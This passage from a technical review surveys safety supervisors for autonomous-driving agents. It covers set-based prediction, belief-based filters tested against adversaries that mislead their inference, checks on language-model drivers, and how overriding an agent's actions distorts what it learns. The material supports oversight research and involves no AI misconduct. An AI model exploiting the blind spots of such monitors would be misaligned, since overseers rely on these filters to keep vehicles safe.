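The researchers attribute most of the extra time to generating every possible path and comparing it with the sets, whereas an agent without a supervisor needs only the path for the action it has chosen. Computing the sets takes little time. In 2017, SPOT took less than 0.05 seconds to predict three seconds of traffic, even though it ran in MATLAB, a fairly slow programming environment. The 2020 version, rewritten in C++ and installed in a test car, took 10 milliseconds on average to predict two seconds.

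### Drivers who exceed the assumed limits

Krasowski and colleagues point out that the physical limits must be chosen carefully. Limits that are too wide make the sets so large that the ego vehicle has hardly any room, but if the limits are too narrow, a driver can end up outside the set and the guarantee no longer holds.

Koschi and Althoff measured how often this happens. In March 2019, they ran their program in a BMW on four drives along a 17-kilometre route near Munich. It predicted the movements of more than 160,000 detected road users, counted over nearly 30,000 planning steps. It also added imaginary road users at the edges of what the sensors could see, in case someone was hidden there. The program made its predictions live in the car, but the researchers planned the car's paths afterwards because they did not yet have permission to let the program drive on public roads.

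Motor vehicles exceeded the acceleration limit of 8 m/s² in 0.03% of cases and the speed allowance in 0.21%. They violated the rules about lanes and staying on the road in 2.27% of cases, and cyclists did so in 31%. Most of the violations came from measurement errors or gaps in the map, such as a cyclist riding where the map had no lane, but some drivers did break the rules.

When the program detects a violation, it relaxes the broken limit for that road user only. For example, if a car brakes harder than 8 m/s², the program raises the limit to the measured value plus a margin of 0.5 m/s². The new limits averaged 9.5 m/s², so the measured accelerations averaged about 9 m/s². A car that braked at 9 m/s² for 2.7 seconds would be 3.6 metres outside a set computed for a limit of 8 m/s². The correction only takes effect from the next prediction, and by then the ego vehicle may have acted on the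 old set.

In nearly all situations, the planner found a safe path through the predicted sets. In one exception, the program had no information about right of way and assumed that an oncoming car might cross the ego vehicle's lane. Better information about the road can let a set-based supervisor allow more maneuvers without weakening its guarantee.

### Later work on caution

The main complaint about these worst-case sets is still that they tend to be overly conservative, although they guarantee safety (*Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes*, 2025).

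One way to shrink them is to account for how other cars restrict each other. Koschi and Althoff's *Interaction-Aware Occupancy Prediction of Road Vehicles* was the first to do this in set-based prediction. For instance, a driver stuck behind a stationary car cannot pass through it, so the set can exclude the positions beyond it in that lane. The Munich road tests did not use this refinement.

*SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) tests how much caution the sets cause when a language model drives. The model ranks three combinations of speed and lane, such as slowing down in the current lane. The supervisor checks them in order, computing which positions the ego vehicle could reach while carrying out each one and staying clear of the other cars. It rejects a combination if no such position exists at some moment within the horizon. If all three fail, it brakes.

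The researchers ran six-second motorway simulations in three settings: four lanes with moderate traffic, four lanes with dense traffic, and five lanes with dense traffic. The table gives the results in that order. The first row shows results for DiLu, an earlier language-model driver without this kind of check.

| Check | Runs without a collision | Distance in completed runs | Time spent in fail-safe braking |
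|---|---|---|---|
| None (DiLu) | 93%, 53%, 77% | 117, 95, 102 m | – |
| Constant-speed prediction | 83%, 73%, 83% | 114, 94, 99 m | 6.5%, 6.8%, 7.3% |
| Set-based prediction | 100%, 100%, 100% | 114, 89, 86 m | 3.8%, 7.4%, 7.9% |
| Set-based prediction and traffic rules | 100%, 100%, 100% | 86, 70, 72 m | 25.9%, 26.9%, 25.8% |

Compared with the constant-speed prediction, the sets prevented all collisions and shortened the distance driven by between 1% and 13%. The traffic rules shortened it much more. They require the ego vehicle to keep a safe distance from the car ahead, and most runs began with less than that, so the car first had to brake hard. The extra braking did not reduce collisions further, because the sets had already prevented them all.

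Using the sets had only a small drawback, partly because the horizon was short. The set-based check looked 1.6 seconds ahead, while the constant-speed check looked three seconds ahead. Lin and colleagues assumed accelerations of up to 12 m/s², which give the circle a radius of 15 metres after 1.6 seconds but 54 metres after three. The evidence is also limited, because each setting had only ten starting situations, repeated three times, and the other cars all followed IDM.

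The time needed for checking was no longer the main obstacle. Checking the model's suggestions took 0.033 seconds on average, although Lin and colleagues measured this with the recorded paths of other cars instead of the sets. The language models took longer than the 0.2 seconds between the simulated car's decisions. GPT-4o replied in 5.56 seconds, and a small model running on the researchers' own computer replied in 0.67 seconds.

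*DualShield* (2026) accounts for the ego vehicle's ability to react, instead of comparing a fixed path with a growing set. Suppose a car ahead might swerve left or right. If no single path avoids both possibilities, a supervisor that checks whole paths would reject them all, even though the ego vehicle can watch which way the other car goes and respond. *DualShield* therefore works backwards from a collision to compute the states from which the ego vehicle could not avoid one, even with the best possible reactions, if the other driver did the worst thing at every moment. All other states form the safe set. The supervisor still guards against every motion within the limits, but it no longer rejects a state merely because no fixed path would be safe.

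*Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed worst case with a small set for each driver, which it enlarges whenever the driver accelerates, brakes or swerves more than before. The planner prepares two paths that begin identically. One is for speed and comfort, and the other is a backup that stays clear of the sets.

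They tested the method on a recorded motorway scene in which a car changes lanes, pauses and then cuts in front of the ego vehicle. Without sets, the planner crashed nine times in 33 runs and averaged 19.9 m/s. With worst-case sets, it never crashed but averaged 15.8 m/s. With the learned sets, it also never crashed and averaged 19.3 m/s, but it came within 1.5 metres of another car, compared with 6.5 metres with the worst-case sets. Each plan took about 34 milliseconds to compute.

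The guarantee is weaker with this approach, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, because it holds only while drivers stay within the sets learned so far. At the start, the method assumes that a driver will speed up or slow down by no more than 0.2 m/s², which allows a deviation of 1.6 metres over its four-second horizon. A driver who has been cruising steadily and then brakes at 8 m/s² could deviate by 64 metres. The worst-case sets in this comparison would not have covered an emergency stop either, because they allowed only 3 m/s², or 24 metres.

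## Adapting the check to what is known about each driver

A supervisor that relies on one predicted decision is unsafe when the prediction is wrong, and one that allows for every possible motion blocks many safe actions. Knowing more about the particular driver would help with both problems. For example, at a gap of 15 metres, the regret model's prediction depends on whether the driver needs 2 seconds or 3.5 seconds to change lanes. A supervisor that could tell these drivers apart could hold the ego vehicle back for the faster driver and let it pass the slower one.

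### Updating a belief about a driver

The supervisor can't measure a driver's type directly, but it can keep a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible type, and revise it as the driver acts. Bayes' rule gives the revision:

new b(θ) ∝ P(observed action | θ) · b(θ)

Here θ is a type and b(θ) is its probability. The supervisor multiplies each probability by the chance that a driver of that type would have acted as observed, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

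Suppose the driver is equally likely to be quick (two seconds per lane change) or patient (3.5 seconds). For illustration, say that a quick driver lets a 15-metre gap go by 30% of the time and a patient one 90% of the time. If the driver lets one such gap go by, the probability of a quick driver falls to

0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 25%

After a second missed gap, the probability that the driver is quick falls to 10%. If the driver then drifts towards the lane line, which quick drivers do ten times as often as patient ones, the probability rises back to 53%.

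The belief can be no more accurate than the percentages it is based on, and the best evidence may come late. In this example, the drift that corrects the belief may already be the start of the lane change that the supervisor was supposed to predict.

### A safe set for each intention

Control engineers use the term "robust controlled invariant set" for a safe set that remains valid no matter what other drivers do within stated limits. *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (2018) treats computing this set as a game between the controller and the disturbances, which here are the other driver's motions.

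The set of safe states is larger when the supervisor has to allow for fewer motions by other drivers. In the earlier motorway example, an ego vehicle travelling at 30 m/s behind a car doing 25 m/s needed a gap of 26.8 metres if both could brake at 8 m/s². If the driver ahead intends to cruise and will brake at no more than 2 m/s², 4.4 metres is enough.

Sahin, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Intention-Aware Supervisory Control with Driving Safety Applications*, describe a supervisor they call a guardian. They compute in advance one safe set for each intention another driver might have, and a more conservative set that holds for any intention. While the car is driving, an estimator infers the other driver's intention, and the guardian switches to the matching set, which leaves the ego vehicle more freedom.

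They compute the sets in advance because the calculation can be slow. In *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2020), one set for keeping a car in its lane took 249 seconds to compute, though a delay in the car's controls made the problem larger.

Sahin and colleagues prove that the estimator and the supervisor are safe together, and demonstrate the guardian in a motorway scenario using driving-simulator data. Such a proof can only cover drivers who behave like one of the models in the library. In the example above, a guardian that had classified the driver ahead as "cruising" could let the ego vehicle come within 5 metres of that driver's car. If the driver then braked at 8 m/s², the ego vehicle could not avoid a crash by braking. Returning to the conservative set would not help, because the ego vehicle would already be outside it.

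*Intention-Aware Control Based on Belief-Space Specifications and Stochastic Expansion* (2024) acknowledges a similar limit. Its controller allows for three intentions (speeding up, holding speed and slowing down) and can keep the risk below a set level even if the other driver is hostile. But it can only assess risks from the intentions on its list. For anything unexpected, the paper recommends a worst-case response, such as an emergency stop or driving to a safe zone, but neither is always possible on a busy motorway.

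### Including future learning in the safety check

A guardian switches sets when it has learned enough, but each set is computed as if the supervisor would learn nothing more. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes future learning in the calculation. Its belief-space safety filter can approve an action that would be too risky given only the present belief, as long as the ego vehicle will find out what the other person is doing in time to respond.

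The main example is a car approaching a person crossing the road. The person may be on foot or on a Segway, a two-wheeled electric vehicle that the rider stands on, and may be heading for any of nine places at the roadside.

The filter first combines positions and beliefs into one joint state. In the example, this state has 18 numbers: five for the car's motion, two for the person's position, two for the probabilities of the types, and nine for the probabilities of the destinations. The filter needs a rule from physics for how positions change and a rule for how beliefs change, which here is Bayes' rule.

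The filter then drops any type whose probability is below a threshold, 0.2 in the example, and ignores the motions that only that type could make. A pedestrian can cross at up to 2 m/s in either direction, and a Segway rider at up to 8 m/s in one direction. If the filter considers both types, the person could be anywhere on a 10-metre stretch one second later, compared with a 4-metre stretch if it drops the Segway rider. The filter considers a dropped type again as soon as its probability rises above the threshold.

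Finally, the filter works out the worst that can happen with the motions that remain. It uses a value V, which satisfies

V(z) = min { g(x), max over the car's actions of [ min over the person's remaining actions of V(next z) ] }

where z is the joint state and x is the part of it that describes positions and speeds. The safety margin g(x) is negative if the car has hit the person or left the road. V(z) is then the smallest margin that will ever occur if the car always makes its best move and the person always makes the most dangerous one still allowed. The safe set consists of all joint states in which V is at least zero.

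Because the next joint state includes the next belief, the calculation covers driver types that drop out of the belief or return to it later. It also covers deception, since the person's most dangerous move may be to mislead the filter, and the possibility that the car's best move is to force the person to reveal their type.

On the road, the filter lets the agent's proposed action through if V would stay above a chosen level afterwards. Otherwise it substitutes the car's best move from the calculation. This guarantees safety if V is exact and the person never makes a motion that only the dropped types could make. Hu and colleagues call the second condition the inference hypothesis.

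### Tests with an exact safe set

Hu and colleagues first tested a simplified version whose joint state has five numbers, few enough to compute V accurately on a grid. They ran 1,000 simulated trials for each of four filters. The times in the table are from this test. In a second test, the person also made motions from types that the filter had dropped, with probabilities as low as 5%.

| What the filter guards against | Failures, hypothesis holds | Failures, hypothesis broken | Average time to finish |
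|---|---|---|---|
| Only the likeliest type | 11% | 16.4% | 4.5 s |
| Types above the threshold, with no allowance for learning | 3.1% | 3.7% | 5.2 s |
| Types above the threshold, with future learning included | 0% | 3.3% | 4.7 s |
| All types at all times | 0% | 0% | 6.3 s |

Accounting for future learning made the filter both safer and faster than one that dropped unlikely types without doing so. The car finished almost as quickly as it did with the filter that relied on the most likely type. However, when the person did something the filter had ruled out (last column of failures), about one trial in thirty failed, while the filter that guarded against all types still prevented every failure.

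### Tests with a learned safe set

The full example has too many numbers for a grid, which in practice can handle only about seven, so Hu and colleagues approximated V with a neural network. They trained the network by reinforcement learning with two opposing agents, one controlling the car and the other controlling a person who tries to make the car fail.

Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, reports 1,000 trials against such an adversarial person. The belief-based filter kept the car safe in 94.3% of them and completed 99.8%. A filter that used only positions, and so had to allow for every motion, kept the car safe in 77.7% and completed 37.6%. A trial seems to count as completed if it ended within ten seconds, even if it ended in a failure. The 2023 paper has matching failure rates and also gives the share of trials that ended both safely and in time, which was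 94.1% with the belief-based filter and 15.4% with the other.

The more cautious filter was less safe, failing 22.3% of the time, but these failures must come largely from errors in the learned network. In theory, a filter that allows for every motion is at least as safe as one that ignores some of them, and in the exact test the cautious filter never failed. The result shows that the belief-based filter was easier to learn well in this example, but not that ignoring unlikely types makes a car safer.

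The 94.3% also depends on a restriction. In the matching 2023 test, the simulator forced the person to obey the inference hypothesis. Hu and colleagues also tried an adversary without this restriction, one trained to attack regardless of the car's belief, and a person who headed for a destination with some randomness.

| Person's behaviour | Belief-based filter: failed | Belief-based filter: failed or timed out | Positions only: failed | Positions only: failed or timed out |
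|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, obeys the hypothesis | 5.7% | 5.9% | 22.3% | 84.6% |
| Adversarial, unrestricted | 36.4% | 36.4% | 8.1% | 84.4% |
| Adversarial, ignores the car's belief | 1.0% | 1.5% | 7.4% | 81.2% |
| Heads for a destination | 0.5% | 0.7% | 5.2% | 54.5% |

The belief-based filter was clearly better than the cautious one on both counts against a person who was not trying to exploit its belief, but it failed more than four times as often against an unrestricted adversary that did exploit it. Ordinary road users are much more like the person in the last row than the adversary in the second, but the second row shows how the filter fails when its inference is wrong.

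However, the adversary was not a true worst case. Lifting the restriction gave it more options, yet the positions-only filter's failure rate fell from 22.3% to 8.1%. A stronger adversary might make either filter fail more often.

Hu and colleagues also tried the method on an intersection scene with another driver, taken from Waymo's recordings. The belief came from a neural network that predicted 64 possible paths for the other car. When the simulated driver suddenly turned left across the ego vehicle's route, the belief-based filter and a filter that guarded against every motion both avoided a collision. A planner that only replanned with the latest predictions crashed. The paper presents this as a demonstration that the method scales, and one intersection is too little evidence to conclude much more.

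### How the opponent misled the inference

The adversarial person learned to keep the car's belief close to 50% for each type. In one trial that Hu and colleagues describe, the person spent the first 4.4 seconds alternating between motions typical of a pedestrian and motions typical of a Segway rider. If one motion is three times as likely from a pedestrian and the next is three times as likely from a Segway rider, the belief returns to where it started.

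The way the car interprets speeds makes this easier. It compares each motion with the average for each type, which is 0 m/s for a pedestrian and 4 m/s for a Segway rider. A person who crosses at 2 m/s in the direction open to both types is halfway between these averages. If the car's model uses the same spread of speeds around both, this motion doesn't help the car tell which type the person is.

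The car eventually turned left, which resolved whether the person was a pedestrian or a Segway rider. The person responded by moving in the direction that a Segway rider could not take, and so had to be a pedestrian. Since a pedestrian could not come back across the road quickly, the car turned right and passed in front.

This kind of deception causes delay but does not violate the inference hypothesis, because both types stay above the threshold and the filter keeps guarding against both. An unrestricted adversary can use a more dangerous strategy, acting like one type until the other falls below the threshold and then switching to the other. A lower threshold makes this harder, and at a threshold of zero the filter guards against every type, whatever it has learned.

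Human drivers rarely try to deceive an automated car, but they can produce the same evidence by accident. A driver who drifts towards the lane line and then back will keep the belief uncertain. A driver who looks patient but is late for an appointment and suddenly pulls out produces the same evidence as the second strategy.

### Certifying the filter by simulation

The mathematical guarantee doesn't apply to the learned filter, because neither the network nor the inference is perfect. Hu replaces that guarantee with a statistical one from conformal prediction, which uses test results to bound errors in new cases drawn in the same way.

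The procedure draws N starting states at random from the learned safe set, simulates ten seconds from each, and counts the failures, k. It then finds a failure rate ε that satisfies

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) · ε^i · (1 − ε)^(N − i) ≤ β

The sum is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the true rate were ε. Hu sets β to 0.00001, so if the true rate were above ε, the test would have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing k or fewer failures.

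With 438 failures in 20,000 trials, the certified probability that the car stays safe is at least 97.34%. The figure is higher than the 94.3% in the first test, probably because every trial began in a state that the filter already rated as safe with some margin.

Wrong inferences caused most of the failures. In 475 trials, the person made a motion that the filter had ruled out, and 338 (71%) of these trials failed. Only 100 (0.5%) of the other 19,525 trials failed.

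One remedy is to demand a larger safety margin everywhere, and raising the required level of V from 0.1 to 0.7 increased the certified safety to 98.7%. But this also shrinks the safe set where the inference works well. Hu instead trained a classifier on a million simulated starting states to predict where the inference would fail. The classifier rejected 4.67% of the states in a separate test. Repeating the 20,000 trials with only accepted states gave 107 failures and raised the certified safety to 99.21%. The inference had still gone wrong in 101 of those failures.

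Rejecting a state does not make it safer. Hu proposes that the system either hand control to the human driver or switch to a more conservative filter with its own certificate for that state. Handing over control just as a confusing encounter begins is not obviously safe, so the value of the 99.21% depends on a good backup for the rest. The check happens only at the start of an encounter, although the car could repeat it at every step.

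Unlike a worst-case guarantee, the certificate applies only to people who behave like the simulated one. Hu argues that a less aggressive person would probably cause fewer failures, which is plausible but unproven. The certificate also provides little evidence about safety against the unrestricted adversary that defeated the belief-based filter in 36.4% of the earlier trials, because the person in the certification test made unexpected motions in only 2.4% of trials.

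The statistics also assume that the filter's interventions do not change the distribution of encounters. Hu notes that this may not hold when people respond strongly to the car. They often do in traffic. In the regret model, for example, slowing down can make a lane change more likely. The assumption is also harder to justify for a filter that may deliberately provoke a reaction to learn someone's type. The simulations include the simulated person's reactions, but if real people react differently, the certified percentage no longer applies to them.

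### When the inference gives no clear answer

A belief-based filter becomes more cautious when its belief is uncertain, because more driver types remain possible. A system that makes a yes-or-no judgement needs a rule for cases where the answer is unknown, and *Gating Before Commitment* (Xu and Sankar, 2026) shows how much that rule matters.

They built a layer that blocks the ego vehicle's planned manoeuvre if it conflicts with what another road user seems to intend. A small language model receives the positions and speeds as text and labels that road user's intention as yielding, blocking, merging, passing or uncertain. The layer adds the model's uncertainty to a score for how badly the intention conflicts with the plan. If the smoothed total is too high, the layer blocks the manoeuvre and steers the plan back towards the middle of the lane.

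The first version counted "uncertain" as half a conflict. It raised nine false alarms in 5.9 minutes of normal driving, all from this rule. In the second version, "uncertain" counted as no conflict and could not trigger a block. The false-alarm rate fell from 1.54 to 0.341 per minute, which is still about one every three minutes.

The tests of real failures covered only five video clips. In the main clip, a car left a rural road and rolled over after an oncoming pickup passed. The layer acted about 0.16 seconds before the car would have left its corridor, and the simulated car stayed on the road in all ten replays. However, the replays all followed the same course, so they amount to a single success.

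The language model was also weak at recognising the intentions that matter most for merging. It identified 23% of merging vehicles and 5% of yielding ones, although the test contained few of either. On recorded traffic, a simple geometric rule detected more than three times as many conflicts at the same false-alarm rate.

Ignoring uncertain predictions reduces false alarms, but the layer then offers no protection when a driver's intention is unclear, so another check has to cover those moments. Xu and Sankar include a check that detects when the planned path leaves the road corridor, but in their tests it only raised a signal and did not change the plan.

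### Giving the prediction to the agent

A designer can also give the uncertain prediction to the learned agent as an extra input, and the agent then learns how much weight to give it. This input supplies the information that Chen and colleagues' unsupervised agent lacked.

The agent could learn to rely too much on the prediction. *Uncertainty-Aware Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving in Mixed Traffic Environment* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by making the agent's value estimates more pessimistic when the prediction is uncertain. A neural network assigns a probability to each of five actions for every nearby human driver. The program measures the uncertainty for each driver by the entropy of these probabilities, which is zero if one action is certain and highest if all five are equally likely. It then averages the entropy over the nearby drivers, giving closer ones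 more weight, to get a radius ε.

During training, the agent estimates the value of an action from the worst set of probabilities within this radius:

target = r + γ · min over Q within ε of the prediction of [ expected value of the next state under Q ]

Here r is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor, and Q is an alternative set of probabilities for the human drivers' actions. The distance between two sets is the amount of probability that has to move between actions to turn one set into the other.

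Suppose one other driver has a 90% chance of staying in lane and a 10% chance of pulling out, and the next state is worth 100 if the driver stays and −100 if the driver pulls out. The plain expected value is 80. The entropy is 0.325, so the worst case moves 32.5 percentage points from staying to pulling out, and the expected value drops to 15. If the prediction were 50–50, the entropy would be 0.69, and the agent would have to assume that the driver will certainly pull out.

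Cheng and colleagues tested their agent in simulated traffic on roads with two, three and four lanes. It completed every test run without a collision. Two earlier agents that used predictions without allowing for error completed between 91% and 100% of runs, depending on the road. A simple rule-based driver also completed every run, but it took 10% longer on three-lane roads and 20% longer on four-lane roads.

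They also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Adding predictions without the pessimism made the cars faster, but fewer of them arrived. Including the pessimism kept most of the extra speed and reduced collisions. This supports the idea that the agent should account for how uncertain a prediction is, though the test was mild. The simulated human drivers all followed IDM, and the aggressive, normal and cautious ones differed only in how erratically they drove and in the minimum gap they kept, which ranged from 1.6 to 2.6 metres.

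Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Data-Dual-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Mixed Traffic*, give their agent two kinds of advice. One neural network, trained on the highD motorway recordings, predicts where the cars ahead in each lane will be after one and two seconds. A second source suggests whether to change lanes by combining a network that imitates human lane changes with MOBIL, a lane-change model that rates a change as impossible if the gaps are too small. The agent receives all of this as input but can act against any of it, including MOBIL's safety rule.

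The simulation modelled human drivers on a three-lane motorway, using IDM for car-following and MOBIL for lane changes, adjusted to match the highD traffic dataset. The table shows what each part contributed.

| Driver | Average speed | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| IDM and MOBIL, no learning | 146.6 km/h | 0% |
| Learned agent without advice | 152.5 km/h | 3.4% |
| With lane-change advice | 157.3 km/h | 2.6% |
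| With lane-change advice and predicted positions | 159.4 km/h | 0.1% |

The predicted positions made the most difference, even though they were off by 4.39 metres on average. A constant-speed prediction would be that far off after two seconds only if the other car accelerated or braked at 2.2 m/s² the whole time, which is unusual on a free-flowing motorway. Simple extrapolation might therefore have been more accurate. The benefit may come from giving the agent any estimate of the near future, rather than from the network's ability to infer drivers' intentions.

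The imitation network's accuracy may also be overstated. It recognised about 96% of lane changes and lane-keeping decisions in the test data, far more than the 67.4% balanced accuracy of the best readable formula on other motorway recordings. Fang and colleagues cut the recordings into sliding two-second windows and divided these at random between training and testing, so windows from the same lane change could end up in both. The formula had to predict the decisions of unfamiliar drivers, which is much harder.

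In denser traffic, the full system's collision rate rose to 0.3%. When a car 100 to 300 metres ahead made an emergency stop, the rate was 1.0%, compared with about 24% for two earlier learned agents. That is a large improvement, but 1.0% is still far too high for a real road.

An agent that receives a prediction as input can learn to drive both faster and more safely, and it needs no list of permitted motions. But the prediction only changes how the agent ranks its actions. If the ranking is wrong, neither Cheng and colleagues' system nor Fang and colleagues' has a final check to stop the car from carrying out the chosen action. A belief-based filter provides that check and could supervise either agent without retraining it, although its protection would still depend on recognising the other driver's type in time.

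## What overriding an agent's actions does to its learning

A supervisor that changes an agent's actions also changes the experience the agent learns from. If the agent proposes to move left and the supervisor keeps the car in its lane, the agent observes the result of staying but not of moving left. What it learns from the step depends on how the supervisor intervenes and on what the program stores afterwards.

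### Masking, replacement and projection

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) reviews 47 studies of methods that guarantee safety during both training and use. It distinguishes masking, which acts before the agent chooses, from replacement and projection, which change an unsafe choice afterwards. Projection picks the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed, whereas a replacement action may have little to do with the proposal.

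These methods differ in how often the car tries each safe action. Suppose a policy chooses "left" 60% of the time, "stay" 30% and "slow down" 10%, and moving left is unsafe. Masking rescales the remaining probabilities, so the car stays in lane 75% of the time and slows down 25%. If the supervisor instead replaces every "left" with "stay", the car stays in lane 90% of the time and slows down 10%, so the agent gets little experience of slowing down. If it replaces "left" with a safe action picked at random, the car stays in lane 60% of the time and slows down 40%.

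Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, so it suits continuous controls better than discrete actions, where it isn't obvious whether "stay" or "slow down" is closer to "left". In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues, 2025), an agent steers a simulated drifting car by proposing how sharply its path should curve, and the filter looks for a similar curvature that keeps the car on the track.

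Projection also hides information from the agent. If the highest safe acceleration is 0.5 m/s², the filter changes proposals of 1, 2 and 3 m/s² to 0.5, and all three earn the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. An agent that proposes 3 m/s² can't tell from the reward that 1 would have been closer to safe.

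The harm depends on where the program places the filter. If the filter is part of the environment, the agent has to learn from experience that all proposals above 0.5 m/s² have the same value. If the filter is the last layer of the policy, each update includes the filter's slope, which is how much the executed action changes for a small change in the proposal. Above 0.5 m/s² the slope is zero, so the agent learns nothing from the step. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two designs have the same optimal values under mild assumptions, but found that aliasing did more harm in the second. With suitable remedies, such as an extra loss for unsafe proposals, the second design could match or beat the first.

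### One overridden step, recorded in different ways

Suppose an agent that learns action values is driving on the two-lane road. It estimates the value of "left" at 130 and of "stay" at 100. It proposes "left", but the supervisor executes "stay" instead. The car earns 5 points and reaches a state whose best action is worth 100. With a discount factor of 0.99, this step is worth 5 + 0.99 × 100 = 104. The table shows how different ways of recording this step would change the estimates.

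| Record | "Left" moves towards | "Stay" moves towards | Agent's preference afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Left" with a collision penalty | −2,000 | no change (100) | "Stay" |
| "Stay" with its own reward | no change (130) | 104 | "Left" |
| "Left" with the reward of "stay" | 104 | no change (100) | None, once it has also tried "stay" |

The regret-based supervisor of 2019 stored the penalised "left" together with a second entry for "stay". Alshiekh and colleagues had already suggested storing both. The penalty applies to every lane change the supervisor rejects, including safe ones, so the agent learns to avoid those too. It may keep avoiding them even if engineers later install a more permissive supervisor.

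The merging supervisor of 2021 recorded only the executed action and its reward. This record is accurate, but it does not directly lower the agent's estimate for "left", so the agent may propose that action again. In a method that learns action values, the error also spreads to earlier states, because their targets use the highest value in the next state. That value would be 130, for an action the supervisor never allows. Masking avoids this if the program takes the highest value among the safe actions only, as Krasowski and colleagues recommend.

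Oh and colleagues use the record in the last row, which describes a world where the supervisor is always present. In that world, proposing to move left has the same result as staying, so the agent has no reason to prefer "stay". If someone switched the supervisor off, the agent could steer into the neighbouring car.

### Why the recorded action can bias a policy gradient

Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. After each step, the program makes the recorded action more likely if the result was better than the policy's average, and less likely if it was worse:

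update ∝ A(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. The advantage A(s, a) is the return from that action minus the policy's average return, and ∇ gives the direction in which to change the network's parameters. Averaged over many steps, the update raises returns only if the recorded actions occur with the probabilities given by π. Overriding breaks this condition if the program records the executed action.

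Suppose the policy chooses "left" 60% of the time, "stay" 30% and "slow down" 10%, and a supervisor replaces every "left" with "stay". Suppose also that staying gives a return of 10 and slowing down gives 12. The car then stays 90% of the time, so the average return is 10.2, and the advantage is −0.2 for staying and +1.8 for slowing down. The table shows the average change to each action's score, the number the network converts into a probability.

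| Recorded action | "Left" | "Stay" | "Slow down" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's proposal | −0.12 | −0.06 | +0.18 |
| The executed action | 0 | −0.18 | +0.18 |

Both records make slowing down more likely, as they should. But recording the executed action attributes the results of every overridden "left" to "stay". This lowers the score of "stay" three times as much as it should and leaves the score of "left" unchanged, so "left", the unsafe proposal, becomes more likely relative to "stay".

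Value-based methods, such as the one the 2019 agent used, don't have this problem, because the value of "stay" is the same whether the agent or the supervisor chose it. The 2021 merging cars used a policy-gradient method that learned from the executed action, so they were exposed to the bias. Their low collision rates don't rule out the bias, because the supervisor was still correcting them during the tests.

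### How the methods compared in a benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, replacement and projection on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and holding a small flying robot steady. They used five learning algorithms and repeated each combination ten times. Every supervised agent stayed within the safety limits throughout training. In the flying task, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones produced the highest average reward and the fewest interventions.

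With projection, small numerical errors sometimes left the program unable to find a safe action. Projection also picks the closest safe action, which lies at the edge of what is allowed, so after several unsafe proposals in a row the agent had very few safe actions left. Masking was easy to apply to a short list of actions and worked well there, which is encouraging for lane-change decisions. For continuous controls, the researchers' version could handle only box-shaped sets of safe actions with the same centre as the full set.

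Recording the agent's own proposal with a penalty for the override gave the highest reward and the lowest intervention rate with both replacement and projection. Agents trained this way even outperformed the average unsupervised agent. Adding the executed action to the record, or recording it alone, helped with projection but did harm with replacement. Krasowski and colleagues suggest this is because replacement changes the action more, so the policy would have been less likely to choose the executed action. The harm was greatest with PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, as expected from the bias in the example.

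They therefore advise recording the executed action only when the algorithm can learn from actions chosen by other policies. The 2019 agent uses such an algorithm, but the 2021 merging cars do not. The ranking of the three methods may not hold for driving, because an agent in a balancing task gets the most reward by staying far from the limits, whereas a driver in dense traffic often has to accept a small gap to make progress.

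### Learning through a perfect filter

Oh and colleagues prove that an agent trained on records that pair "left" with the reward of "stay" can learn to drive as well as any safe policy, provided the filter is perfect and stays in place. This holds even though such records seem the least informative, since they don't show that the agent's proposal was unsafe.

Let Ω* be the largest safe set. An action is safe in state s if every state it could lead to is in Ω*. A filter φ turns a proposal a into an executed action φ(s, a), and it is perfect if it meets two conditions:

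- φ(s, a) is safe for every proposal a.
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe.

The second condition makes the filter least restrictive, because it never blocks a safe action. The theorem also assumes that every training run starts in Ω*, that rewards are bounded, and that the environment's rules don't change over time. Its conclusions are:

- The car never leaves Ω* during training.
- Any learning algorithm that converges in environments of this kind also converges with the filter in place.
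- If a policy's return through the filter is within ε of the best possible, then the filtered policy is within ε of the best return any safe policy can achieve.

The first conclusion follows directly from the definition of the filter. The second holds because, to the algorithm, the filtered world is just another environment with fixed rules. The third needs a comparison of two equations for the best achievable value V(s). With the filter, the agent may propose anything:

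V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ · E[V(s′)] }

Without it, the agent may choose only safe actions:

V(s) = max over safe a of { r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)] }

Over all possible proposals a, the filter's outputs φ(s, a) are exactly the safe actions. The first condition on the filter excludes unsafe actions, and the second includes every safe action by passing it through unchanged. Both equations take the maximum over the same options, so they have the same form and the same solutions. When γ is below 1, there is only one solution, because applying the right-hand side to two different candidates shrinks the distance between them to at most γ times what it was. The best values must therefore be equal.

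By definition, a policy's return in the filtered world equals the return the car earns when the filter corrects that policy in the real world. Any gap of ε in the filtered world is therefore the same in the real world with the filter on, which completes the proof.

The same argument works for a filter that blocks some safe actions, as long as it always passes the ones it permits. The agent can then reach the best return available within the filter's limits, so learning through the filter adds no long-run loss beyond that caused by the actions it forbids. The theorem doesn't cover how quickly the agent learns or how the policy would behave without the filter.

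### The Safety Gymnasium tests

Oh and colleagues measured both returns and safety violations on two robot-car tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks. In one, the car had to reach a goal among four pillars. In the other, it earned points for driving quickly along a circle inside a walled square. They compared filtered agents with Constrained Policy Optimization and with an unfiltered agent that used the same learning algorithm, soft actor-critic.

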